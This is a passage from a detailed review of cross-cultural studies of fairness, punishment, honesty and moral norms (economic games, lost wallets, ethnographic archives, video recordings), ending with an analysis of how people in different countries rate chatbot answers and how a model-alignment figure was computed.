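| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

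*In Lamalera, the researcher replaced the real offers with invented ones, most of them lower, to see whether people would reject them.

The smallest possible offer was not common in any society. Responders came closer to pure selfishness, and in about half of the societies they rejected so few offers that their behaviour was consistent with it. In some of these societies, however, such as the Aché, hardly anyone received a low offer. The Tsimane accepted every offer, although nearly half were for 30% or less. The Hadza, by contrast, rejected 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau rejected offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half.

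A proposer who offers half may be generous or may fear rejection. The researchers therefore calculated which offer would have earned proposers the most, given how often people in their society rejected offers of each size. In every society where they could do this, the average offer was higher than the most profitable one, although the difference was clear in only about half of them. An ordinary dislike of risk cannot explain the difference. To account for the offers of the Shona in Zimbabwe, a proposer would have to value a 50% chance of $9 at no more than 4 cents. But players did not know how often others would reject, and a selfish player who was pessimistic about the chance of rejection could have made offers like these.

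Dictator games are a better test, because the second player cannot reject the offer. The Orma gave away 31% of the money on average, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%. These gifts were 60% to 86% as large as the same societies' ultimatum offers, so fear of rejection probably explains only part of those offers. Few people in the three societies gave nothing, which is typically the most common choice among students.

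Group membership accounted for about 12% of the variation in individual ultimatum offers, similar to the share of variation in altruism that lay between countries in Falk and colleagues' survey. The relevant group was often smaller than a people or a country. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40%, while those in smaller camps offered 27%, even though people move freely between camps. In one Ecuadorian community where the Achuar and Quichua often intermarry, Achuar proposers offered 43% and Quichua proposers 25%. The researchers paired players from the two groups at random, so proposers from both faced the same chance of rejection.

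### Markets, religion and community size

Two traits of the societies accounted for 47% of the variation in their average offers. One was how much people depend on cooperation beyond the immediate family, as whale hunters in Lamalera do. The other combined involvement in markets, settlement size and political complexity. The measures were rough, since the field researchers ranked the societies by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until everyone agreed on the order.

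A second, improved project covered 15 populations, including five from the first, and fixed the stake at one day's wage everywhere. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) analysed the decisions of 2,148 people. They measured each community's market integration as the average percentage of calories that its households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. The figure was 0% for the Hadza, 7% for the Tsimane and 100% for a town in Missouri.

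| Game | Range of average offers across populations | Increase in offers for each additional 20 points of market integration |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 26–47% | 3.4 points |
| Ultimatum | 25–51% | 2.0 points |
| Third-party punishment | 20–43% | 2.2 points |

Market integration alone accounted for 52% of the variation between populations in average gifts in the dictator game, but a model with market integration, religion and several other traits accounted for only about 10% of the variation between individuals.

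Henrich and his co-authors argue that trade with strangers works better when people expect fair treatment from them, so norms of fairness towards strangers spread with markets. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already treat strangers fairly will find it easier to trade. The first project complicates the theory, because people who worked for wages offered more than their neighbours among the Orma but not in any of the six other societies tested. Henrich and his colleagues think the whole group shares the norm, so people learn it whether or not they trade. Market integration may also be a proxy for some other difference between societies. The Au and the Sursurunga, both of Papua New Guinea, made relatively high offers with little involvement in markets.

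The evidence on religion is weaker. Christians and Muslims gave about 6 percentage points more in the dictator game and 10 more in the ultimatum game than people who followed a local religion or none, but hardly any more in the third-party game. These differences disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent. About nine in ten participants were Christian or Muslim, so the comparison group was small, and the researchers call their conclusion tentative.

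### Who pays to punish

In ratings from 57 societies, people found an angry remark more acceptable when the offence was worse. In the money games, people had to pay to express their disapproval. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports this part of the second project. Before learning what the first player had done, each responder or observer said which possible offers they would punish. This showed how people would react to a very low offer even where nobody made one.

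In every population, more people were willing to punish as offers fell from half towards nothing, but how many varied widely. In five populations, fewer than 15% of responders would reject an offer of 10%, while in four others, more than 60% would. As observers, about 28% of the Tsimane and Hadza would pay to punish someone who gave nothing, compared with over 90% of the Gusii and Maragoli in Kenya. Differences between societies accounted for 34% of the variation in the lowest offer a person would let pass in the ultimatum game and 38% in the third-party game, about three times their share of the variation in offers in the first project. The researchers had chosen populations with very different ways of life, which tends to raise this share, but age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth explained little of the difference between populations.

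Responders in six of the 14 non-student populations also punished generosity, becoming more willing to reject offers as these rose from half the sum towards all of it. In two of these populations, at least half of the responders would refuse even the whole sum. Researchers had found similar refusals in Russia and China, so this is not unique to villagers in New Guinea.

Populations that punished low offers more also gave more in the dictator game, where nobody could punish them. This fits theories in which punishment sustains norms of sharing and people gradually come to follow those norms for their own sake. The 2010 analysis also found more punishment in larger communities. Its statistical model predicts that the most common policy will be to accept any offer in a community of 50 people, and to reject every offer below half in one of 5,000. The researchers suggest that fear of a bad reputation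 is enough to make people follow the rules where everyone knows each other, but that larger communities need strangers to enforce them.

### Punishing people who cooperate

Students in different countries can also behave very differently when they play the same game repeatedly and can punish one another. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the four-person public goods game described above. Groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, members saw what the others had contributed and could spend tokens to deduct points from them. Each token deducted three points.

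If three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three have 24 tokens each and the fourth has 44. If each of the three then spends three tokens on punishing the free rider, they end up with 21 each and the free rider with 17, less than the 32 that cooperating would have earned. Punishment can therefore make cooperation more profitable than free riding, provided that members aim it at free riders.

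In some cities, players often punished members who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and his co-authors call this antisocial punishment. The table lists the cities from least to most antisocial punishment, with average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
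| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Students in every city punished free riders, with only slight differences in severity. Cities differed far more in antisocial punishment, which is the punishment of people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston, but in some other cities it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders. When punishment was possible, students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90).

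The ranking of cities in the table also depends heavily on whether the rules allowed punishment, so neither half of the experiment could show by itself which students were more cooperative. Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than those in Boston, and students in Athens contributed more than those in Melbourne. With punishment, students in Boston contributed almost twice as much as those in Muscat, and students in Melbourne contributed about two and a half times as much as those in Athens.

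Revenge explains some of the antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had punished them, but those punished in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities. A player may also punish someone who contributed the same amount to try to raise everyone's contributions, or may resent a generous player for making the rest look bad.

Students also punished cooperators less in countries with a stronger rule of law, and in countries where people condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging more strongly. In a commentary on the study, the economist Herbert Gintis linked antisocial punishment to a lack of democracy. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China is an exception, with a poor score on political freedom but little antisocial punishment. The study included only about 70 students per city,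 all from similar middle-class backgrounds, so its results may not apply well to farmers or factory workers in the same countries.

### How children come to follow local norms

*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of adults and children in eight societies. Participants played a version of the dictator game in which they chose between a generous and a selfish division. According to ASU Now's *Choose the generous reward* (2019), the researchers also made two videos, one describing the generous option as right and good to choose and the other saying the same of the selfish option. Participants then said which video was "most correct". Adults were more likely to choose the generous option in communities where most people thought the generous video was correct.

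Children's choices hardly differed between societies until about age 8 to 10. At around the same age, children also began to respond to unfamiliar norms, and this responsiveness developed similarly in all the societies. House and his colleagues conclude that people everywhere develop the same psychology for responding to norms, and that societies come to differ because children encounter different norms.

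Their result on new norms is the most important part of the argument, because a similar response to an unfamiliar norm is more direct evidence of a shared way of learning. Schooling or experience with money could explain why older children behave more like local adults. The result doesn't show how far children would take this learning, because a child who follows an instruction from a video may only be doing what the experimenter seems to want.

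Punishment appears to develop in a similar way. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), a companion study of 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, found that children in all six followed similar paths and began to punish selfishness towards others in middle childhood. Adults' willingness to pay for such punishment varied greatly in the earlier games, so societies may diverge mostly after children start punishing. That comparison is uncertain because the two projects used different tasks and populations.

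### What players take the game to be

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that players in different places face the same situation. The payoffs are the same, and experimenters generally tested whether people understood them, but someone can calculate every payoff correctly and still see the game as a gift, a test of character or a windfall to share. Baumard and Sperber raised this possibility in their reply to the WEIRD critique, and the anthropologists' own reports support it.

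The Orma recognised the public goods game at once. They called it "the harambee game", after the collections villagers hold to build a school or a road, and contributed 58% of their money on average. In Papua New Guinea, a person who accepts a large gift owes the giver a heavy debt, and the giver may later ask for repayment in an unwelcome form, such as political support. This could explain why the Au and Gnau refused generous offers even though the game was anonymous and nobody could collect the debt. In Lamalera, where the stake was worth about ten days' wages, dividing it may have seemed like dividing a whale, which crews share out in fixed parts among many people. The Hadza made low offers and often rejected them. They share meat too, but they complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into camp.

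The harambee example is the most convincing, because the players themselves made the comparison. Researchers suggested several of the others after seeing the results, and a field worker who knows a society well can probably find some custom to match almost any result. To help the Aché understand the ultimatum game, the experimenter compared it to the way they divide the fat of hunted animals, so their high offers are weak evidence that they would have thought of sharing meat by themselves.

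Differences in procedure do not explain the whole pattern. Using the same instructions, Henrich obtained average offers of 26% from the Machiguenga, 34% from the Mapuche in Chile and 48% from students in Los Angeles. In experiments with students, deliberately changing the description, such as by presenting the proposer as a seller who sets a price, usually moves offers by only about 10% of the sum. But the effect could be larger elsewhere, among people for whom the description recalls an important local custom.

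The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, quoted in The Psychologist, warned against reading too much into anonymous games because people in ancestral societies lived in small groups where everyone knew everyone. Anonymous punishment would then have been too rare for evolution to adapt people to it. Henrich and his co-authors found that people in the smallest communities gave and punished less than people in cities. They argue this counts against a related idea, that people treat strangers well because they mistakenly apply instincts for dealing with relatives and friends. If that were true, people in the smallest communities should be at least as fair to strangers as people in cities.

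The 2010 paper interprets the games more narrowly. It argues that cash and anonymity make players think of dealing with a stranger, so they follow local norms for people with whom they have no lasting relationship. On this view, low offers from the Tsimane don't imply that they are unfair to their relatives and neighbours. People who share food every day could still make low offers because their society has few norms about strangers. The games are therefore good evidence that societies differ in how they treat money in anonymous dealings, but not a sound basis for ranking them by general generosity.

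### Lost wallets

A field experiment avoids some of these problems because its participants do not know they are taking part. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in supposedly lost wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, museums, post offices and other public places in 40 countries. Each assistant said they had found the wallet nearby and had to go. The wallets were transparent cases holding a shopping list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also contained a modest sum in local currency. The researchers recorded whether anyone emailed the owner.

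In nearly every country, employees were more likely to write to the owner if the wallet contained money. A purely selfish employee would have kept the money, and would not have bothered to write about a wallet without any. The rate rose further when the researchers tried a much larger sum in the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland. They explain this partly by concern for the owner and partly by self-image, since keeping a wallet full of cash feels more like theft than ignoring one with no money. To help test whether concern for the owner mattered, they compared wallets with and without a key, which was valuable only to the owner. In the same three countries, employees were more likely to write if the wallet contained a key.

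Overall, people in Switzerland and the Nordic countries wrote to the owner about a large majority of wallets, while people in China, which had the lowest rate, did so for only a small minority. As in many of the money games, societies largely shared the direction of an effect but differed in the level of the behaviour.

The level is disputed because an employee who does not send an email may still be honest. Email is less common in everyday life in China than in much of Europe, and a receptionist in China may think it proper to keep the wallet in a drawer until its owner returns. Yang and colleagues tested this in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* (2023), a replication in several Chinese cities. They also checked whether staff still had the wallets. Few employees had emailed, but most of the wallets were safe.

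The distortion could be large. Suppose that employees in two countries keep 80% of lost wallets safe for their owners, but email the owner about three quarters of those wallets in the first country and one quarter in the second. Measured by emails, the rate of honesty would be 60% in the first country and 20% in the second, although employees in both are equally honest. Researchers use tests of scalar invariance to detect this problem in questionnaires, but it can arise just as easily when they measure behaviour.

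Counting safe wallets is also an imperfect measure of honesty, because it treats an employee who forgets a wallet in a drawer the same as one who guards it carefully, and the owner may never learn where it is. The true difference in honesty between China and Switzerland is probably smaller than the email rates imply, but the replication cannot show how much smaller because it did not count safe wallets in Switzerland. Differences in email habits cast less doubt on the effect of money, because Cohn and colleagues compared wallets with and without money in the same country, where employees in both conditions had the same email habits.

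## Ethnographic records and recordings of daily life

Nearly everyone in the studies so far, apart from the employees who received lost wallets, was responding to a researcher's question or task. Two other sources come closer to ordinary life. Anthropologists' descriptions of the societies they lived in mainly show what people call good, and video recordings show what people do at home.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

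Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used anthropologists' descriptions to test a theory called morality as cooperation. It holds that moral rules are solutions, some evolved and some invented, to problems of cooperation that people face again and again. These problems arise in situations where everyone can gain, such as the public goods game, and not where one person's gain is always another's loss. Drawing on game theory and evolutionary biology, the theory derives seven kinds of moral conduct:

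- Helping kin. Relatives share genes, so genes that lead people to help their relatives can spread.
- Helping one's group. People often gain by acting together, but only if they can coordinate, so they value loyalty and local conventions.
- Reciprocating. Exchange breaks down if some people take benefits and give nothing back. Returning favours and punishing cheats prevents this.
- Bravery. Rivals for food or territory can avoid a damaging fight by displaying their strength instead.
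- Deference. Such a display settles the dispute only if the weaker rival gives way.
- Dividing fairly. Rivals can also share what they are competing for.
- Respecting property. Or they can leave it with whoever had it first.

The theory predicts that people in every society will consider all seven good. The one exception it allows is that people may condemn cooperation, such as loyalty among bank robbers, when it undermines some larger cooperation.

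### What ethnographers wrote about 60 societies

The texts came from the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies in which anthropologists have labelled paragraphs by topic. Curry and his co-authors used a random sample of 60 societies across six world regions. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year with a working knowledge of the language. The researchers extracted the paragraphs labelled as ethics or norms and searched the rest of the archive for relevant terms. This produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 works, the oldest from 1704.

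Two of the authors read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven kinds of conduct as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then independently coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. Agreement was moderate overall (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect). It was poor for fair division (0.14), because the third coder counted any praise of sharing, while the authors counted only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute. The three sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgement, but never about whether the judgement was favourable. They discussed their differences until they agreed on 962 judgements, of which 961 were favourable.

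| Conduct | Favourable judgements | Unfavourable judgements | Societies with a favourable judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 (90%) |
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 (72%) |
| Deference | 133 | 0 | 35 (58%) |
| Bravery | 101 | 0 | 32 (53%) |
| Dividing fairly | 17 | 0 | 9 (15%) |

The one contrary case is the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to their ethnographer, admire open theft because it shows that the thief is dominant and unafraid. Seven other paragraphs report that the Chuuk approve of respecting property. Curry and colleagues suggest that a display of strength outweighed respect for property here. That is plausible, but it also shows how hard the theory is to refute, because when people condemn one kind of cooperation, a defender of the theory can usually find another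 kind that it interfered with.

In a 2018 article for ProSocial World, Curry wrote that everyone agrees cooperating is the right thing to do. The paper more cautiously calls the seven kinds of conduct "plausible candidates" for universal moral rules.

### Silence and selection

Sixty societies and seven kinds of conduct give 420 combinations. The coders found favourable judgements for 264 of them and nothing for the other 156. In those 156 cases, people may approve of the conduct, disapprove of it or not care about it.

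Where the archive has no evidence that a society approves of one of the seven kinds of cooperation, Curry and his co-authors think that people usually do approve and that nobody wrote it down. They found evidence for more of the seven kinds in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43). The Somali and the Khasi, for example, had evidence for only one kind each, and gaps in the archive are a much more likely explanation than these peoples not valuing the other six. The researchers also found no text that described people as indifferent to any of the seven. They did not formally code for indifference, but they say they would have noticed it.

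Approval is missing from the texts because coverage is thin, but what fuller texts would contain is unknown. The lack of contrary cases is therefore stronger evidence when more societies have evidence on a norm. If a quarter of all societies condemned fair division, nine chosen at random would all approve of it about 8% of the time. If only 5% of societies condemned respect for property, 54 chosen at random would all approve of it about 6% of the time. The records are therefore good evidence that few societies condemn respect for property, but much weaker evidence about fair division.

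These calculations assume that the gaps are random, but ethnographers choose what to write about. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in supernatural punishment in 15 cultures, lists systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples among the weaknesses of databases built from ethnographies. The definition of the "ethics" label in the Human Relations Area Files gives loyalty, courage and filial piety as examples, so the paragraphs that reached the coders were especially likely to concern these virtues. An ethnographer who learned a people's ethics from its elders would also hear a lot about respect for elders.

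Curry and his co-authors accept that ethnographers recorded moral judgements somewhat haphazardly, and conclude that their own figures are probably too low. But if ethnographers mostly noticed virtues they already recognised, the unrecorded judgements could include disagreement as well as agreement. Ethnographers also like to report surprising customs, though, and would probably have reported a people who despised bravery or thought it wrong to help relatives. The lack of such reports is some evidence of agreement.

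The wording of the texts is another problem. Under the coding instructions, a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Like "stealing" in the values surveys, "loyalty" already contains a judgement, which may be the ethnographer's own.

### Broad categories

The seven categories are so broad that societies with very different rules can count as agreeing. Seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises both count as reciprocating. Fair division covers both equal and proportional splits. In a comment printed with the paper, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The one who did more work thought a proportional split was fairer, while the other preferred an equal one. Curry and his co-authors reply that their theory predicts this, because people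 choose the form of cooperation that benefits them most.

They also acknowledge that societies differed considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own other people. A society that keeps slaves and one that forbids slavery can therefore both count as respecting property. Whether the two agree morally in any important sense is a philosophical question, but their shared principle doesn't determine how either would judge a runaway slave.

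Many of the rules may also apply only within the group. The coding instructions count favouring one's own group and going to war to defend it as helping the group. They require only that people condemn stealing "from your group at least", so a people who punish theft within the group but praise raids on their neighbours' cattle would still qualify. The theory allows for this, since it predicts that people will see harm in some conflicts between groups as morally neutral.

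Fairness and returning favours appeared less often than duties to family, group and superiors. Curry and his co-authors suggest this may be because people in these societies dealt less with strangers of equal status. That would fit the results of the money games, in which offers to anonymous partners varied widely. The ethnographic records are therefore much better evidence for shared duties within groups than for shared duties towards everyone.

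Societies that recognise all seven kinds of conduct may still rank them differently. The researchers had the impression that some societies put family before group while others did the reverse, and that in some the duty of revenge was overwhelming while in others group solidarity mattered more. They could not measure this because they had recorded only whether each value was present. Priorities can also differ within a single tradition. The philosopher David Wong, in another comment on the paper, points out that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow righteousness and not his father. Curry and his co-authors reply that their theory predicts different priorities, because societies face different problems of cooperation, but this study did not test that prediction.

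Critics also argue that morality covers much more than cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom notes that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead. Smith and Kurzban point to the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they say people have obeyed even when starving. Curry and his co-authors reply that much of sexual morality is also about cooperation, since infidelity, for example, breaks an agreement between partners. They add that Hindus may protect cows because they regard them as family. With seven kinds of cooperation to choose from, a researcher can easily explain almost any rule this way. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* instead derives its categories from the texts, because ready-made frameworks may miss some of the moral concerns of non-Western societies.

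The study found near-perfect agreement on conduct that the researchers chose because their theory predicted approval. People everywhere could approve of cooperation even if morality includes much else. The researchers came across views on chastity and other sexual conduct in the texts but did not code them. The values surveys found some of the largest differences between societies on divorce and homosexuality, which the ethnographic study left out.

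### Related societies and the extension to 256

Societies are not independent cases, because they inherit and borrow rules from one another. If one people splits into five and all five keep their ancestors' rule against theft, a researcher may count five societies although the rule arose only once. The same thing happens when missionaries bring a rule to five unrelated peoples. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Curry and his co-authors used a sample designed to reduce it, but they accept that it is not completely solved.

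The problem could weaken the evidence considerably. Suppose the 54 societies with evidence on property amounted to only 18 independent cases. If 5% of independent cases condemned respect for property, researchers would have about a 40% chance of finding no examples among 18, compared with 6% among 54. The observed agreement is real even if it comes from common ancestry, because people who inherited a rule still hold it. But common ancestry makes it riskier to generalise to other societies, or to conclude that each society adopted the rule because it faced the same problem.

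The seven kinds of conduct appeared about equally often in all six regions, but each region had only nine to eleven societies, so the study could have detected only large differences. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the research to another 196 societies, for a total of 256, by counting words instead of reading every paragraph. For each kind of conduct, they compiled one list of words for the virtue and another for the corresponding vice. They began with their own and their colleagues' suggestions and added related terms from WordNet, a database of English words. Then they removed false matches, such as the synonyms for male genitalia that WordNet suggested for "member".

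Alfano and colleagues again found most of the seven in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people obtain their food. They checked the word counts for the original 60 societies against the earlier coding and concluded that the method was valid. The bravery results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the new category also includes generosity.

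Counting words is a weak way to look for contrary cases because it can show that a text discusses theft, but usually not whether people approve of it. The sentence about the Chuuk's admiration for open theft would probably have counted as a mention of a vice. Using the whole archive also gives up the sample chosen to limit Galton's problem, so 256 societies do not provide four times as much evidence as 60. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (Malik, Youk and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a dictionary built from crowd-sourced annotations of texts. It may recognise moral language more accurately, but it is still limited to what ethnographers wrote down.

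### Small requests on video

Video recordings show whether people help one another in practice, at least in small ways. In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) analysed 41 hours of recordings of 363 people cooking, eating, working or talking with family, friends and neighbours. The people recorded spoke English, Italian, Polish, Russian, Lao, Cha'palaa (Ecuador), Siwu (Ghana) or Murrinhpatha (northern Australia). The researchers set no task and mostly stayed away during filming. They counted every time one adult prompted another to give immediate practical help, for instance by asking for a knife or visibly struggling to reach a light switch.

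The researchers found 1,100 occasions when someone asked for help, or one every 2.3 minutes on average. The rate ranged from one every 1.2 minutes among Siwu speakers to one every 4.4 minutes among Cha'palaa speakers. Most of this difference came from what people were doing. People asked for help every 1.7 minutes on average during shared tasks, but only every 7.7 minutes when they were just talking. After accounting for activity, the researchers found no statistically significant overall effect of language.

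In the 950 cases where the other person clearly helped, refused or ignored the request, the totals were as follows:

| Response | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 752 | 79% |
| Ignored the request | 108 | 11% |
| Refused | 90 | 9% |

People helped relatives and non-relatives at similar rates. When they refused, they gave a reason about three quarters of the time and simply said "no" only 7% of the time. They hardly ever gave a reason for helping. Rossi and colleagues infer that people in all eight communities expect one another to help with small things, so only a refusal needs explaining. This pattern is better evidence of a shared norm than the rate of helping alone, which could be high just because people avoid making requests they expect others to refuse.

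The languages also differed in some ways. English and Italian speakers were more likely to say something like "sure" as they helped, perhaps because they more often phrased requests as questions. Murrinhpatha speakers had about three times the average odds of ignoring a request. Joe Blythe, who recorded them, speculates that this may be a way of coping with persistent demands for goods and services. However, a different researcher coded each language. When the other seven researchers independently coded some of the English recordings, they agreed on the type of response only 66% of the time. The team then narrowed the instructions and recoded the responses, but part of the Murrinhpatha difference could still come from the coder.

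The similarity in refusals is also less certain than it looks, because the recordings include only six refusals in Murrinhpatha and seven in Cha'palaa, too few to reveal moderate differences in how often people give reasons. All the Murrinhpatha recordings came from one place, and many of the English ones came from a university campus.

Helping varied much less between these communities than offers did in the money games. But passing a knife takes almost no effort, while players in the games often divided a day's wages or more. The people in the recordings also knew one another and could expect help in return, unlike the anonymous players. Because the two kinds of study differ in both ways, comparing them cannot show whether lower stakes or familiarity makes people in different societies behave more alike.

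## Which AI answers people in different countries prefer

People give up nothing when they choose between two chatbot answers, but developers train reward models on these choices, so it matters whether the choices differ between countries. Most early preference datasets could not show whether they do, because they recorded little or nothing about the people who chose.

### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each choice to a detailed profile of the person who made it. In late 2023, the researchers had 1,500 people born in 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected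 the participant's values, and two about something that people in their community disagree about.

PRISM's sample is narrower than its 75 countries suggest. All the participants spoke English and did paid tasks on the same online platform, and most were white, Western and educated. The United Kingdom and the United States each had a quota of at least 300 people, together about 40% of the total.

Some models ranked differently by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. Chance could explain part of these differences, because rankings from random groups of 100 participants also varied a great deal. People in different regions also asked about different topics, with Americans asking about abortion more often than people anywhere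 else. A model could therefore rank higher in one region because it handles the topics people there ask about well, even if everyone would judge the same answer alike.

Disagreement between individuals is better established. In Kirk and colleagues' data, participants preferred different answers even to nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?" The most popular model in the American sample had a 45% chance of winning against three others picked at random. This is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people still preferred some other answer. What participants had said they wanted from a model also correlated only weakly with what they valued in the answers they chose, so a survey of stated preferences would have been a poor substitute for the ratings.

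### The same answers in five countries

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of differing topics by showing people the same prompts and answers. For the study behind their Community Alignment dataset, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's adults by age, gender, education and region. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as asking for a wedding toast, productivity tips or gift ideas for a niece. Each participant saw 20 of them, translated where necessary, and chose the best of four answers to each.

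All four answers came from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. One was its default answer. The researchers picked the other three by hand from answers the model gave when prompted to express different values. Two were from opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced between them. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of the two on the World Values Survey's map, traditional versus secular-rational or survival versus self-expression. For the rest, it was gender roles or individualism versus collectivism.

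On the first dimension, the secular-rational answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5 and the traditional answer 0. On the second, the self-expression answer scored 1 and the survival answer 0. A participant's position on each dimension was their average score. Someone who chose one secular-rational, one balanced and one traditional answer would therefore score 0.5, the same as someone who chose the balanced answer three times.

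Scores were distributed similarly in all five countries, peaking near the middle but spreading widely, with many people towards each end of both dimensions. These dimensions separate countries when people are asked about the importance of God or the acceptability of homosexuality, but they did not separate them by the chatbot answers people preferred. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were ordinary and non-political. A request for productivity tips gives people little reason to think about religion, so the result does not show that Indians and French people would agree about answers on divorce.

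The wide spread within countries partly reflects the design. The researchers focused on these two dimensions because individual preferences varied most along them in a pilot study, and they chose answers to represent the extremes. Each score also rests on few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if they were evenly divided. The main analysis excluded every case where the participant chose the default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time, leaving about three choices per dimension for a typical American.

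With so few choices, scores vary widely by chance alone. If people picked at random among the three remaining answers, 37% would score 0.33 or lower after three choices, and 37% would score 0.67 or higher. So individuals probably differ less than their scores suggest. Random choices would also pull every country's average towards 0.5, so some of the similarity between countries could come from people who ignored the values in the answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged the answers on something other than values.

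Countries did differ in how often people chose the default answer:

| Country | Default answer chosen |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

People in the United States may have liked the default's values more than people in India did, since it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values. They may also have liked its style, which the translations may not have preserved equally well. Careless answers would also bring a country's figure closer to the 25% expected from random choice.

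If most disagreement lies within countries, a model that matches a country's average can still fail many of its people. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give an example of two equal-sized groups, one in which 80% of people prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall figure of 50% but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

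### How the 41% match was computed

Zhang and colleagues also gave the prompts to 21 language models and let them answer freely. They report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. This figure was not calculated as the share of people's choices that the models would have matched.

GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the balanced answer that participants had seen. On each dimension, an answer scored 1 if GPT-4o rated it more secular-rational or more self-expressive, 0 for the opposite and 0.5 for a tie. The researchers averaged these scores across prompts to place each model on the same two dimensions as the participants. They then took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the participants who scored at least that high on both.

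Suppose the lowest model scores were 0.55 for secular-rational values and 0.6 for self-expression. A person who scored 0.7 and 0.8 would count as a match, but a person who scored 0.9 and 0.4 would not. Someone who scored 1 on both would also count, even if no model scored close to 1 on either. Because the figure depends on the lowest-scoring models, adding another model could raise it but never lower it.

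The 41% figure also depends on the noise in people's scores. If the lowest model scores were both 0.5, and people made three random choices on each dimension, about 63% would reach the minimum on either dimension alone and 40% on both. A similar figure could therefore arise even if nobody cared about the values in the answers. Leaving out the default answers probably lowered the figure too, because they leaned the same way as the models, and including them shifted people's scores towards self-expression.

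The finding that the models lean one way is more reliable than the percentage. In English, almost all their scores fell on the secular-rational side of one dimension and the self-expression side of the other, while people's scores centred on the middle of both. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi.

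Even this finding depends partly on the judge, GPT-4o. Its labels matched the researchers' for 80–84% of comparisons on the traditional dimension and 88–91% on the survival dimension. However, its instructions associated survival values with an ethnocentric outlook and low tolerance, and self-expression with gender equality and environmental protection, so an ordinary polite answer might count as self-expressive simply because it is tolerant. A judge told to consider only concern about money and physical safety might have placed the models closer to the middle.

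### Why the choice of answers matters

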